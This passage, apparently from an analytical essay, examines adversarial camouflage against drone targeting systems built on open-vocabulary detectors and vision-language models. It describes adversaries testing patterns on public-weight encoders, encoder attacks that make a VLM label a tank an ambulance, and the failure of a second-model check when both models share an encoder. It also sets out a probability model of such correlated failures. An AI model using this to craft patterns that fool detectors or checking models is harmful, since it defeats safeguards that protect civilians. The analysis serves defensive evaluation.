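of the time. With new paint every 60 days and 30 days to collect pictures and retrain, the software is out of date half the time. If the defender needs only three days, that falls to 5%.

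A good enough open-vocabulary detector could make D very short. The operator might only need to add "truck with white stripes" to its prompts on the day the first picture appears. Newdick suggests that a drone could learn to seek out the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. If the prompt didn't work, fine-tuning on a small set of photographs might be enough, judging by how much 288 pictures helped in the TNO tests. A VLM could also label new footage, which would speed up retraining of the smaller models on drones.

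This could be especially valuable in the United States, where procedures make retraining slow. Pierson, a former director of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt. Pierson also says that foundation models have already reduced the need for large labelled datasets.

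But Pierson also blames approval processes that freeze a model once it has passed. If a new prompt or a fine-tuned layer needs the same approval as a new model, the defender may save little time. Skipping approval is also risky. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in the France 24 report, warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. A hastily written prompt could cause the same error.

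The other possible advantage is the VLM that checks the detector's results. It can use the whole scene and can reject an excavator for lacking a gun. A decoy then has to fool two models instead of one, and the operator can change the question the VLM is asked without retraining it.

### A rehearsal copy for the adversary

Humphreys's cycle is slow for both the painters and the defender. Painters who know nothing about the drone's model have to paint trucks, send them out and see which ones come back. A public encoder removes much of this delay. All the models in the system that Barkley and colleagues built have public weights, so an adversary could download them, test thousands of patterns on images of a truck and keep the ones that work best from many angles.

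Rehearsal shortens A, just as text prompts shorten D. If the adversary can now change patterns every six days, a defender who adapts in three is again out of date half the time. Repainting hundreds of trucks takes days however quickly a computer produces the designs, which somewhat limits how often painted patterns can change. Panels or printed covers would be faster to change.

The adversary would also search for the pattern that the model handles worst, which would be much more harmful than a merely unfamiliar one such as stripes. Stripes work only if the model happens to handle them badly. The transfer experiments on satellite classifiers suggest that a pattern found by search might survive a change of prompt or some fine-tuning. The printed patches that stopped robot arms show that computed patterns can work through a real camera, though only at short range and under fairly stable conditions.

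The defender can rehearse attacks too, and could train the model on the most damaging patterns before they appear on the battlefield. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret would also help, because the adversary's copy would no longer exactly match the real system. Secrecy works best if fine-tuning changes the encoder substantially, because a frozen public encoder would still match the one in the adversary's copy.

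### When both checks fail together

The value of a second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Let $q_d$ be the chance that a decoy fools the detector and $q_v$ the chance that it would fool the VLM. If ρ is the correlation between these failures, the chance that the decoy fools both is

$$P(\text{both})=q_dq_v+\rho\sqrt{q_d(1-q_d)\,q_v(1-q_v)}$$

Suppose a decoy has a 40% chance of fooling each of two models. If the failures are independent, it fools both 16% of the time. The figure rises to 28% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5, and to 40% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second model adds no protection.

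If two models share an encoder, the correlation between their errors could be close to 1. Zini and colleagues attacked only the encoder when they altered a picture of a tank so that a VLM identified it as an ambulance. A second model with the same encoder would receive the same false information, and its matching answer would make the operator more confident in the mistake. If a whole fleet uses that encoder, a pattern that fools one system may fool all of them until someone notices.

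Different encoders should lower the correlation, but perhaps not to zero, since attacks computed on CLIP also work on models with other encoders. To settle this for the Barkley system, a researcher could compute one patch against Grounding DINO and Qwen3-VL together, then count how often it fools both models and how often only one. Liang and colleagues attacked Grounding DINO and a smaller Qwen3-VL, but computed a separate patch for each.

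A system that needs both models to agree, however, misses a tank if either model fails. With the same 40% failure rates, it misses the tank 64% of the time if the failures are independent and 40% if they always coincide. Adding a second check can therefore protect an ambulance while making it easier to hide a tank. To protect against hidden targets too, the defender needs another way to start the search, such as a thermal camera that raises its own alerts when the ordinary camera's model detects nothing.
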